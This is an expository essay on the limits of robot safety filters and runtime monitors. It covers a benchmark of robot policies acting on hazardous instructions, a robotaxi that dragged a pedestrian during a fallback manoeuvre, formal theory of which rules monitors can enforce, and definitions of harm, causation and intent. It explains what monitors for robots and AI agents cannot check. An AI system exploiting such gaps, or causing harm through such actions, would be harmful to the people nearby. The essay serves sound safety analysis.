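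The drain cleaner also shows that a hazard may cause harm only after another person acts. Sinha and colleagues mention that a request to clean the kitchen includes an unspoken expectation that the robot won't mix bleach and ammonia. Suppose the robot pours bleach into a bucket and leaves to fetch a mop. While it is away, a resident adds a cleaner that contains ammonia, and the mixture gives off toxic gas. Adding the bucket's contents to the state is not enough, because the outcome depends on someone who may not have entered the room yet. The robot can lower the risk by fetching the mop first or by telling the residents what is in the bucket.

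### Do robot policies refuse to start such hazards?

If the filter's model lacks these variables, the policy has to prevent the harm. *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current policies hold back when carrying out an instruction would create a hazard. Staging real accidents would be dangerous, so the researchers generated videos of them. They took opening frames from DROID, a public collection of real robot recordings, and used an image-editing model to add a hazard to each. For a fire scene, the edit fills a pot on a gas stove nearly to the brim with oil but leaves the burner off. A video model then generated the robot's action and the resulting accident. Human reviewers discarded clips with implausible motion or unclear labels.

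Two of the dataset's six categories cover direct harm, in which the robot threatens a hand or a whole person with a dangerous object such as a knife. The other four cover indirect harm:

- **Fire:** the robot turns on a gas stove or handles a heated container, and oil boils over or ignites.
- **Electrical:** it puts a powered appliance into a sink full of water.
- **Water:** it opens the tap over a sink that is already full.
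- **Falling:** it pushes an object towards the edge of a table or shelf.

The test set contains 1,200 hazardous scenes, with instructions in Chinese, Japanese, English and Swahili. Each of 13 policies received the opening frame and the instruction and returned a short series of motor commands. A response counted as unsafe if any of the first six values in any command exceeded 0.01 in size, which in effect means the robot moved. Ten policies moved in every scene. The other three moved in 95.67, 98.92 and 99.92 percent of scenes.

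These figures don't measure how well the policies foresee accidents. Demonstrations usually show a robot carrying out a task, so a policy trained on them tends to move the robot in response to almost any instruction. The criterion also counts a movement towards the stove knob the same as a movement away from it.

Yin and colleagues then retrained one of the policies, WoG, on 6,000 hazardous clips and 6,000 ordinary demonstrations. For the hazardous clips, the correct action was to stand still. A second part of the training used the future shown in each clip. Let c be the cosine similarity between the policy's internal representation of the scene and instruction and a representation of that future. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The training penalty was

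1 − c for safe clips, and max(0, c − 0.2) for hazardous clips

This pulls the policy's representation towards ordinary outcomes and pushes it away from accidents.

| Category | Scenes in which WoG moved, before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: hand | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| Direct: person | 100% | 8.5% |
| Indirect: fire | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Indirect: electrical | 100% | 8.5% |
| Indirect: water | 100% | 8.5% |
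| Indirect: falling | 99.5% | 18.0% |
| Average | 98.92% | 9.67% |

The retrained policy still moved in about 12 percent of the indirect-harm scenes, compared with 4.5 percent of the direct-harm scenes. Its success rate on simulated tasks without hazards also fell, from 73.7 to 64.1 percent in the most affected test and from 46.9 to 43.8 percent in another.

Retraining clearly changed when the robot moves, but the reason is less certain. The safe training clips were real recordings, while the hazardous ones came from edited images, so the policy may have learned partly to recognise traces of editing. Testing the policy on harmless edits, such as a pot of oil on a table with no stove nearby, would help rule this out. The results also come from predicted commands, not from a physical robot in a kitchen.

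The benchmark treats standing still as the correct response in every scene. That is reasonable while the tap is closed, but if water is already running into a full sink, a robot that stands still lets it overflow. Yin and colleagues plan to collect examples in which the robot actively makes a hazardous situation safe.

### When stopping causes the harm

Stopping can injure someone immediately if the robot is carrying a load. If a robot carrying hot soup brakes hard because a person has stepped in front of it, the gripper can stop in time while the soup keeps moving towards the person. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with a Franka arm carrying water. When the controller did not model the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller modelled the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

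The gentler stop takes 0.14 seconds longer, which adds 7 centimetres to the stopping distance of an arm that slows steadily from 1 m/s. A filter that calculates the collision envelope from the faster stop would therefore start the gentle one too late. The experiment covers one trajectory of a fixed arm, so the figures would differ for a mobile robot, but the same choice arises for any robot carrying an open container.

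A fallback manoeuvre can injure someone who is already hurt, as happened in a San Francisco crash on 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024), which operated the driverless taxi involved, published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, with her underneath. In the fallback manoeuvre, it then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging her.

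Exponent traced this second movement to two errors. The software estimated the pedestrian's position inaccurately and therefore classified the impact as a side collision, which triggers a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the taxi's position and drove on.

According to the software's records, the taxi had been in a side collision and had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place, which satisfied the conditions for pulling over. The records did not show that a person lay under the car. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The taxi finally stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the software into a degraded mode.

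Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines in the two reports and finds that the taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. The harm therefore began well within any practical prediction horizon, so a longer horizon would not have prevented it. He adds that the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres) without the wheel slip. He warns that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

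The manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this industry term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily one that minimises it. The taxi had recent data indicating that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. In his view, it should have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars, which had stopped and blocked traffic, may have encouraged a design that clears the lane quickly, though the reports don't confirm this motive.

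Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said the updated software would have kept the vehicle stationary in the October crash, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's closing summary of its investigation (NHTSA, 2025).

Staying still also carries risks, however. In an earlier investigation of Cruise cars that braked hard or became stuck, NHTSA (2024) concluded that the danger from a stuck car depends heavily on where it is. The agency found that none of the stuck cars had caused a crash or an injury, but that cars that braked hard had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

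A crash count also misses harm to people who are nowhere near the car. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and had the car moved to a nearby garage within minutes. The ambulance service said that the officer had resolved the problem quickly, and the report does not link the delay to any patient's injuries. A filter that checks for contact would not have flagged the stationary taxi, because the stop was hazardous only in that the ambulance needed the same piece of road.

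Many cars stopping at once can create a hazard that no single car's filter represents. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* describes a three-hour power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that stranded more than 1,000 Waymo cars. Most moved again after a few minutes, but 60 had to be removed manually. Residents called the emergency number to report the stopped cars, tying up the lines, and the head of the city's emergency management department warned that such a surge of calls can delay the response to life-threatening emergencies. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal regulator identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers.

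Koopman recommends that after a collision, the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. This would probably have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, where the staff connected within seconds. But reaching staff can take longer. Jalopnik cites officials who said it had taken up to three minutes to reach Waymo's staff in an emergency, and in one San Francisco incident someone waited 53 minutes on the company's emergency hotline.

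## What can any runtime monitor enforce, however much it observes?

A filter that receives the whole world state, including the coffee level, the soup's temperature and the guest's allergy, can distinguish the laptop from the tray, but it still cannot enforce some requirements. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limit for computer security. Its monitors watch a program step by step and halt it just before a forbidden step, as firewalls do. The argument doesn't depend on what the steps are, and Schneider saw no obstacle to using such monitors in safety-critical systems.

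A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a system. For a kitchen robot, it might begin with picking up a pan, putting it on the hob and turning the knob. Schneider's monitor has access only to the trace so far and the next step, not to later steps or other runs. It can therefore enforce only requirements that meet three conditions.

### Schneider's three conditions

A runtime monitor has only one trace, so it can enforce a rule only if that trace is enough to determine whether the robot has complied. One trace is enough for "Never move a knife to within a metre of a child", but not for "Answer calls for help within two minutes on average, over all runs". Under the second rule, a run with a four-minute delay is acceptable if the other runs are quick and unacceptable if they are just as slow. One trace would be enough if the limit applied to the average within each run.

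*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar limit on response times as an example of a hyperproperty, a requirement that relates several traces and so cannot be checked on one alone. Formally, an ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each described by all its traces. Secrecy is often a hyperproperty too. Suppose the neighbours must not be able to infer from a robot's errands whether its owner is ill. A trip to the pharmacy on Tuesday reveals nothing if the robot makes the same trip in weeks when the owner is well. Causation also involves a second trace, in which the robot acted differently.

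A run can end at any moment, for instance because the battery dies, so the requirement must not allow later steps to undo a violation. Suppose a run is acceptable only if the robot has put its knife back in the drawer. The robot then violates the requirement from the moment it takes the knife out until it puts it back, so a monitor that allows no violation can never let it take the knife out. If the requirement instead forbids pouring an ammonia cleaner into a bucket of bleach, nothing the robot does afterwards removes the violation. In symbols, if a finite trace τ violates the requirement, then τ followed by any continuation σ must violate it too.

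The last condition is that every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. "Turn the stove off eventually" fails this condition if an unfinished run counts as acceptable. After an hour with the stove on, the robot may still turn it off in the next minute. Only an endless run in which the stove stays on violates the requirement, and a monitor can observe only finitely many steps of that run.

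Requirements that meet all three conditions are safety properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definition. A property P is a safety property if, for every trace that violates P, there is a number i such that no continuation of the trace's first i steps satisfies P. In other words, the violation happens at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can undo it. The definition does not involve danger, so "never play music after ten at night" is also a safety property.

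Alpern and Schneider contrast this with a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. Whatever has happened so far in a run, some continuation still satisfies it. They prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "keep the bottle upright until it stands on the shelf" joins "never tilt the bottle before it stands on the shelf" with "put it on the shelf eventually". A monitor that can only stop the robot can enforce the first part but not the second.

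In Schneider's example of the same split, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except serve the customer, but it cannot make the seller serve. Likewise, once someone has asked for insulin, a filter can block all the robot's other tasks, but if the robot then stands still, it breaks no rule and the person gets no insulin.

To enforce a safety property, the monitor runs a state machine alongside the system. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The machine has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the current state has a transition for that step. If it does, the step goes ahead and the machine updates its state. If it doesn't, the monitor halts the program. A collision filter also enforces a safety property,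 because any trace that enters the failure set has a first moment of entry.

### Events the filter can observe but not prevent

Schneider proved that every requirement these monitors can enforce is a safety property. However, they can't enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating controllable events from only-observable ones. A monitor can prevent a controllable event by stopping the system, but it can't prevent an only-observable event, such as the tick of a clock.

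Suppose a rule for a computer system forbids any login for at least 3 time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can block logins until the 3 time units have passed, so it can enforce the rule. A robot could follow a similar rule that makes it wait three minutes after a child enters the kitchen before turning on the stove.

The other rule requires a delivery within 3 time units of every request. Consider this trace:

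request, tick, tick, tick

After three ticks without a delivery, the trace still complies, because the delivery could come before the fourth tick, so the monitor has no violation to act on. A fourth tick without a delivery would violate the rule, but the monitor can't block a tick. The rule is a safety property, since no later delivery can repair the missed deadline, but no monitor of this kind can enforce it.

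Basin and colleagues turn this into an exact test. A requirement is enforceable if and only if a system that has not yet done anything complies, a computer can decide which finite traces may still belong to a compliant run, and every violating trace has a finite opening that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an only-observable event. The delivery rule fails the last condition. In a trace where only the clock goes on, every irreparable opening ends in a tick, which a monitor can observe but not prevent.

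"The stove is off within ten minutes of being turned on" has the same form. If the stove is left on and there is one tick a minute, the trace still complies after ten ticks and violates the rule at the eleventh. Basin and colleagues do not count it as a violation when a system stops before its deadline, but if the filter freezes the robot in the ninth minute, the burner stays on.

Schneider had already noticed that a monitor can't enforce a limit in seconds but can enforce one that counts the system's own steps, because halting the system also halts the count. A robot under the rule "turn the stove off within 100 of your own movements" would comply if the filter stopped it after the hundredth, but the soup would still boil over. A rule can thus be fully enforceable and give no protection if the process that does the damage continues after the robot stops.

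The passage of time is only one of the events that a robot's filter can observe but not control. The filter can block the command to let go of a glass, but not the fall that follows. It can keep the robot from turning on the hob, but it can't stop a hot plate from giving off heat after the power is off. It can't control people's movements either. "Never move a knife to within a metre of a child" largely concerns the robot's own motion, and a filter that allows for braking can enforce it by blocking commands. "No child is ever within a metre of a knife the robot is holding" is also a safety property, but a child can violate it by walking up to a stationary robot.

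### What if the filter can act as well as block?

Robot filters usually correct commands or switch to a backup policy rather than just halt the machine. Schneider considered monitors that let the program substitute another step for a forbidden one, and concluded that they can enforce no more requirements than monitors that only halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, found that a larger class is enforceable by edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own.

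An edit automaton gets much of its extra power from holding actions back. Suppose a household robot's shopping software sends an order line by line, and the rule is that every order must end with the owner's approval. An order violates the rule until the approval arrives, so the rule is not a safety property. The automaton can suppress each line while the software continues as if the shop had received it. If the owner approves, the automaton sends the whole order; otherwise it sends nothing.

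Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce essentially all "infinite renewal" properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when it keeps returning to a point where the run so far complies. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some that are neither. The rule about putting the knife back is in the class if there is only one knife. With two, the robot could always take out one knife before returning the other, so each would be returned repeatedly but they would never again be in the drawer together.

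In theory, an edit automaton can enforce the one-knife rule by suppressing "take out the knife" until "put it back" follows. This is useless in a kitchen, because the robot can't chop onions with a knife that is still in the drawer. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, and that it cannot delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Most of a robot's physical actions produce results the robot needs for its next step, have effects that depend on timing, or both.

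Inserting actions is more useful to a robot than holding them back. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions according to whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both or only observe them. If the backup policy can turn the knob, "stove off" becomes an action that the filter can insert, and the ten-minute rule comes within reach. However, this presupposes several things:

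- **Knowledge:** the filter must know that the stove is on and for how long.
- **Skill:** the backup policy must be able to find and turn this particular knob. Braking, the usual backup, requires no such skill.
- **Time:** the filter must step in early enough for the whole manoeuvre.
- **Access:** the gripper must be free and the way to the stove clear.

The time needed depends on how reliably the robot can turn the knob. Suppose the robot takes 1.5 minutes to get back to the stove, and each attempt to turn the knob takes half a minute and succeeds nine times out of ten. If failures are independent, three attempts all fail once in 1,000 cases. The trip and three attempts take 3 minutes, so the robot must set off by the seventh minute. If the knob is jammed, the failures are not independent, and a fourth attempt won't help either. A stove with a remote switch would remove most of this difficulty,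 because the filter could cut the power without moving the arm.

A rule that requires the robot to act can also conflict with other rules. In Schneider's setting, monitors running side by side can enforce all their rules, because halting the program satisfies every one of them. Halting does not satisfy a rule that requires action. If a child is standing in the kitchen doorway, the collision filter requires the robot to wait, while the stove rule requires it to go through. The designer must decide in advance which rule takes priority, or make the robot start back earlier.

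### The price of a stricter rule

Schneider also describes a way around an unenforceable requirement P, which is to enforce a stricter rule P′ that permits only runs satisfying P. The monitor for P′ may also stop runs that satisfy P. In the extreme case, P′ permits no runs at all, which satisfies every requirement but makes the system useless.

For the stove, "never turn it on" is such a rule. The filter only has to block one action, and the robot can then never miss the ten-minute deadline. Suppose a robot turns on the stove 1,000 times a year and would forget about it twice. The ban prevents both accidents, but it also prevents 998 harmless uses. A less drastic option is for designers to rewrite a deadline as a rule about when the robot must start back.

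The same method works for some hyperproperties. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks really enforce a stricter rule that they can check on each trace separately. For example, a monitor could forbid the robot to leave the flat. Its errands then can't reveal an illness, but the owner has to find someone else to fetch the medicine.

Collision filters also enforce a stricter rule than avoiding contact, because they keep the robot inside an invariant set. With a fixed wall and an exact model, the largest such set excludes only runs that would end in a crash. The filter blocks harmless runs when it has to allow for events it can't predict, as when a collision envelope stops the robot for a person who was about to stand still.

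### Which harms are safety properties?

Avoiding most consequence-level harms is a safety property over the world state. A burn, a broken vase or a ruined laptop appears at an identifiable point in the trace, and no later event, such as replacing the laptop, removes the damage from the trace.

Recent monitors for AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses the actions) build on this. *VIGIL* (2026) takes Schneider's result as the limit of what a monitor can enforce, and checks rules such as "this action is allowed only after that check". *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that a household agent will violate safety rules about objects and their states, which it takes from the benchmark SafeAgentBench. Its monitoring adds less than 50 milliseconds. Its rules show that engineers can write many household hazards in a form that a monitor can check. However, *Toward Safe LLM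 Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that monitors for AI agents guarantee safety only for one step or a short horizon, and that no current system reliably connects safe single actions to safe completion of whole tasks.

The following examples assume a filter that observes the whole world state but can only block the robot's commands.

| Requirement | Type | Can the filter enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
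| The robot never pours ammonia into a bucket of bleach | Safety property | Yes, by blocking the pour |
| Nobody ever pours ammonia into the robot's bucket of bleach | Safety property | Only by a stricter rule, such as never filling the bucket |
| The soup never boils over | Safety property | Only by a stricter rule, such as never turning on the hob |
| Insulin eventually reaches the person who asked for it | Liveness property | No |
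| Calls for help wait less than two minutes on average over all runs | Hyperproperty | No |

Adding a 15-minute deadline turns the insulin requirement into a safety property, because every violation then happens at a definite moment that a monitor can recognise. But a filter that only blocks commands can't stop the deadline from passing without the insulin. It would need a backup policy that can fetch and deliver it.

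## Can a filter tell whether the robot caused a harm, or was meant to?

A robot arm brushes against a shelf, the shelf falls, and the vase on it breaks. The trace is the same whether the shelf would otherwise have stayed up for years or had a failing bracket and would have fallen a second later anyway.

| | Arm touches the shelf | Arm stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Sound shelf | Vase breaks | Vase stays whole |
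| Failing shelf | Vase breaks | Vase breaks a second later |

The flats differ only in the last column, which shows what would have happened otherwise. The trace doesn't contain that information. A sensor that detects cracks in brackets would help only if the robot also knew how long a cracked bracket holds.

A causal model supplies this knowledge. It consists of variables, an equation that determines each variable from others, and background factors it takes as given. The shelf example needs only one equation, in which the vase breaks if the arm touches the shelf or the bracket is failing. To find out what would have happened otherwise, an analyst changes the arm's action, leaves the bracket as it was, and solves the equation again.

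A filter with a causal model has one advantage over an investigator who arrives after the accident, because it can simulate the events in both columns of the table before the arm moves. It then needs a rule for turning the comparison into a verdict.

### Harm as a comparison with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what they call the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, by which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They compare the action taken, a, with a default action, ā, which may be doing nothing or following a standard procedure. If the action in context x led to outcome y, the harm is

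h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have produced. P is the probability of that outcome, given everything that actually happened, and U is the value of an outcome to the person affected. Because of the maximum, only cases in which the default would have been better add to the harm.

Suppose a whole vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0, and the default is to stay away from the shelf. When the robot breaks the vase, the harm is 1 if the shelf was sound and 0 if it was about to fall, because the vase would have broken anyway. If an investigator thinks there was a 30 percent chance that the shelf was about to fall, the harm is 0.7.

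Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show why outcome statistics can't replace the causal model. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent, so the survival rate is the same. But half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

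The expected benefit, defined in the same way for improvements, is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 in both cases, which is the rise in survival from 50 to 80 percent. A trial measures only this difference, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Survival rates of 50 and 80 percent are compatible with any expected harm between 0 and 0.2.

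A filter trained on records of robot accidents has the same problem. The records show how often each motion ended in breakage, but not how many of the broken objects would have broken anyway. Richens and colleagues prove that learning algorithms without counterfactual reasoning will choose needlessly harmful actions after certain changes in their environment. They propose subtracting λh from the value of an outcome, where h is the harm and λ sets how much extra weight it receives. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

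### Harm as causation

Many people would say that the arm broke the vase even in the flat with the failing bracket, because the arm got there first. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a definition that agrees with them. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worth less to the person than a default utility d, the level the person could reasonably expect.
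- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test whether an action caused an outcome, in the technical sense used here, the analyst changes the action and checks whether the outcome changes, but may hold other variables at their actual values. The shelf model therefore needs separate variables for "the arm knocked the shelf down" and "the shelf collapsed by itself". In the actual run, the shelf was already on the floor, so it did not collapse by itself. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the touch, the vase stays whole, so the touch caused the breakage. With d = 1, the value of a whole vase, the robot did harm.

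Richens and colleagues can reach the same conclusion with a second version of their measure, which ignores causal paths the analyst chooses. If the analyst ignores the touch's effect on whether the shelf collapses by itself, only the direct harm of the touch remains.

| | Total harm (Richens) | Direct harm (Richens) | Harm (Beckers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound shelf | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Failing shelf | 0 | 1 | Yes |

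Total and direct harm measure different things, and the equations don't determine which one matters. Richens and colleagues compare two cases. In one, a thief takes one dollar from a man, which stops a second thief from taking two. In the other, a woman shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief harmed the man and might hesitate to say that the woman harmed the captive. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the analyst adjust the result by choosing which causal paths to count, and ask for a principled way to choose them.

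The definitions can also disagree when an agent follows the rules. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor prescribes the recommended medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took the default action. Under the definition with a default utility, the doctor harmed the patient. The definitions disagree in the same way if a robot's standard procedure is to dust every shelf and the sound shelf falls while the robot is dusting it.

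Richens and colleagues would choose a different default in the medical case. To judge whether the medicine itself did harm, they compare it with no treatment and find that the harm is positive. They also argue that the rival definition is too broad, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being what people would call harmful.

### How the default changes the verdict

Both definitions leave the choice of default to whoever applies them, and this choice matters most when the robot does nothing. Richens and colleagues contrast a doctor who fails to give a required treatment with a passer-by who has no duty of care. The patient dies in both cases. The doctor's inaction did harm because the default was to give the treatment. The passer-by's default was to do nothing, so the harm is zero, although the failure to help may still be wrong.

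Suppose a resident falls asleep with a pan on the stove, and a household robot notices but carries on folding laundry. If the robot was sold to fold laundry, the natural default is to carry on, so the formula gives zero harm. If it was sold to look after a person with dementia, the default is to turn off the stove, so the same inaction is a harm. The two cases differ only in what the residents were entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

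The driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco shows that the default also matters when a machine moves. Pulling forward harmed her if the default after a collision is to stay put, but the formula gives zero harm if the default is the programmed manoeuvre of pulling over, because the taxi did exactly that. A manufacturer that may choose its own default could therefore make the harm done by its standard procedures count as zero.

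The list of available actions can also change the verdict. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Avoiding injury is worth 1, the injury from the fence 0.5, and the worse injury from hitting the stationary car 0. The car harmed Bob because hitting the fence caused his injury, but it did not "strictly" harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse.

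That verdict assumes the car could only hit the fence or do nothing. Bob claims he would have found a way round if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the model should include a third action, alerting Bob, that leads to an outcome worth 1, and the car strictly harmed him. The same dispute can arise when a robot's filter makes it swerve or brake hard to prevent something worse. Beckers and colleagues claim only to show exactly where the two sides disagree, not to settle the dispute.

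### Causes that unfold over time

The shelf model contains a single decision, but a robot makes thousands in one run, and the cause of an accident may be a pattern among them. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, by Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), deals with patterns of this kind. One property of a trace causes another if three conditions hold:

1. The trace has both properties.
2. The most similar traces without the first property also lack the second.
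3. No narrower property meets the first two conditions.

In a robot version of one of their examples, a vase falls if a child bumps the shelf at the start or if the robot bumps it at any time. In this run, the child stays away and the robot bumps the shelf on every pass. The cause is "the robot bumps the shelf at least once". "The robot bumps the shelf on every pass" is too specific, because the vase would still have fallen if the robot had missed the shelf once. "The child or the robot bumps the shelf" is too broad, because the child did nothing.

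The second condition compares traces, so causation is a hyperproperty, which a monitor can't check on one trace alone. The result also depends on what counts as similar. One common rule treats one trace as closer to the actual run than another if its changes are a subset of the other's. If one trace omits the first bump and another omits the second, neither is closer under this rule. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) adapts the logic of "would" and "might" to such cases. The vase *would* have survived if it survives in all the closest traces where the arm stays away, and *might* have survived if it survives in at least one of them.

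An endless run may have no closest alternative. Suppose the robot bumps the shelf forever, and we ask what would have happened if it had stopped. Stopping after 1,000 bumps is closer to the actual run than stopping after 100, and stopping after 10,000 is closer still. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore require only that, for every run without the cause, some run at least as close to the actual one lacks the effect.

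Sometimes the harm is a relation between runs, as when a robot's trips to the pharmacy reveal its owner's illness. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) extends the causal definition to sets of runs. Given two runs that together leak a secret, its method identifies the inputs responsible. In the pharmacy example, that input would be the illness, which a rule about what the neighbours see need not mention.

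To run such a check, a robot would need a model of the whole system, the trace, a measure of similarity and a formula for the harm. The trace is usually available. The model would have to cover the shelf, the child and everything else that could have changed the outcome. The algorithm of Finkbeiner and colleagues also requires a complete run, given as a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats forever, but a filter has only the opening. Researchers developed these methods mainly to explain errors already found by a model checker, a program that searches a system model for violations.

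Computing time is another obstacle. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) shows that, even for safety properties, the state machine describing a cause can grow exponentially with the number of states in the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the description of the effect. These are worst cases, and Finkbeiner and colleagues report that a prototype of their algorithm is practical to run.

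Carelli and colleagues also report a more encouraging result for monitoring. If an effect is certain to become apparent after finitely many steps, as a broken vase is, then so is its cause. A monitor would not have to wait forever for the cause to be complete, though it would still need the system model to recognise it.

For preventing accidents, however, the actual cause may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) distinguish the actual cause from two other kinds of explanation. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw is the actual cause, which matters for blame. Each throw is a sufficient reason, because either one alone would have broken the bottle. A contrastive explanation gives the smallest change that would have saved the bottle, which is for neither of them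 to throw.

In the failing-shelf example, the touch is the actual cause of the breakage, but keeping the arm away doesn't save the vase. The contrastive explanation is that the arm stays away and somebody repairs the bracket in time. A filter that only blocks commands can keep the arm away, but it can't get the bracket repaired. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that checking either kind of explanation is PSPACE-complete, so all known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case.

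### Can a filter detect intent?

Intent, unlike causation, depends on what someone believed and wanted rather than on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by a causal model, the probabilities the agent assigns to different situations, and the value the agent places on each outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. To test this, the analyst fixes the outcome at the value the action would give it and checks whether some other action becomes at least as good.

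Suppose a host who wants to feed a guest tells a robot to hand her a bowl of peanuts, and she eats them and has an allergic reaction. The host values feeding her at 1, a reaction at −10, and the effort of giving the order at −0.1. The host thinks the chance of an allergy is one in a thousand, so the expected value of the order is 1 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.89. If the guest were going to eat the peanuts anyway, saying nothing would be worth 0.99 and the order would be pointless, so the host intends to feed her. If only the reaction were settled in advance, the host would still give the order, so the host does not intend the reaction.

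The other host knows about the allergy and wants her to fall ill. To this host, the reaction is worth 5 and the meal nothing. Giving the order is worth 4.9, but if the reaction were going to happen anyway, saying nothing would be worth 5. This host therefore intends the reaction. In both cases the robot hears the same words, carries the same bowl along the same path, and the guest falls ill, even though one host meant to help her and the other was assaulting her.

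Adding the allergy to the world state wouldn't help the filter tell the hosts apart, because the guest is allergic in both cases. The hosts differ in their beliefs and values, which don't appear in the motor commands or the state of the room. A malicious user can also hide their beliefs and values by giving an ordinary-sounding command.

The robot's planner is easier to examine if it chooses actions by calculating the expected value of their outcomes. A designer can hold an outcome constant in the planner's model and check whether the plan changes. A robot that pushes past someone to reach a ringing phone would still go to the phone if nobody were in the way, so it doesn't intend the push. This test needs access to the planner, which a filter that receives only motor commands doesn't have. A policy trained on human demonstrations may not contain explicit probabilities and values to test.

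Even with full access, the answer depends on how the analyst divides events into variables. In one thought experiment, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops before reaching five others. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model has a single variable for both, that person intends the death.

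Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect autonomous agents to rely mainly on a different quantity, the degree of blameworthiness, which an agent can calculate before it acts. It starts from how much more likely the action makes the bad outcome than an alternative would, and falls if the alternative is costly:

blameworthiness = δ · (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is the increase in probability, and N, a number larger than any of the costs, sets how much they count as an excuse. The blameworthiness is the largest value over all alternatives. Suppose the vase breaks with probability 0.9 if the arm takes the short route past the shelf and 0.1 if it takes a detour, so δ = 0.8. If the detour costs 2 units more and N is 10, the blameworthiness of the short route is 0.64.

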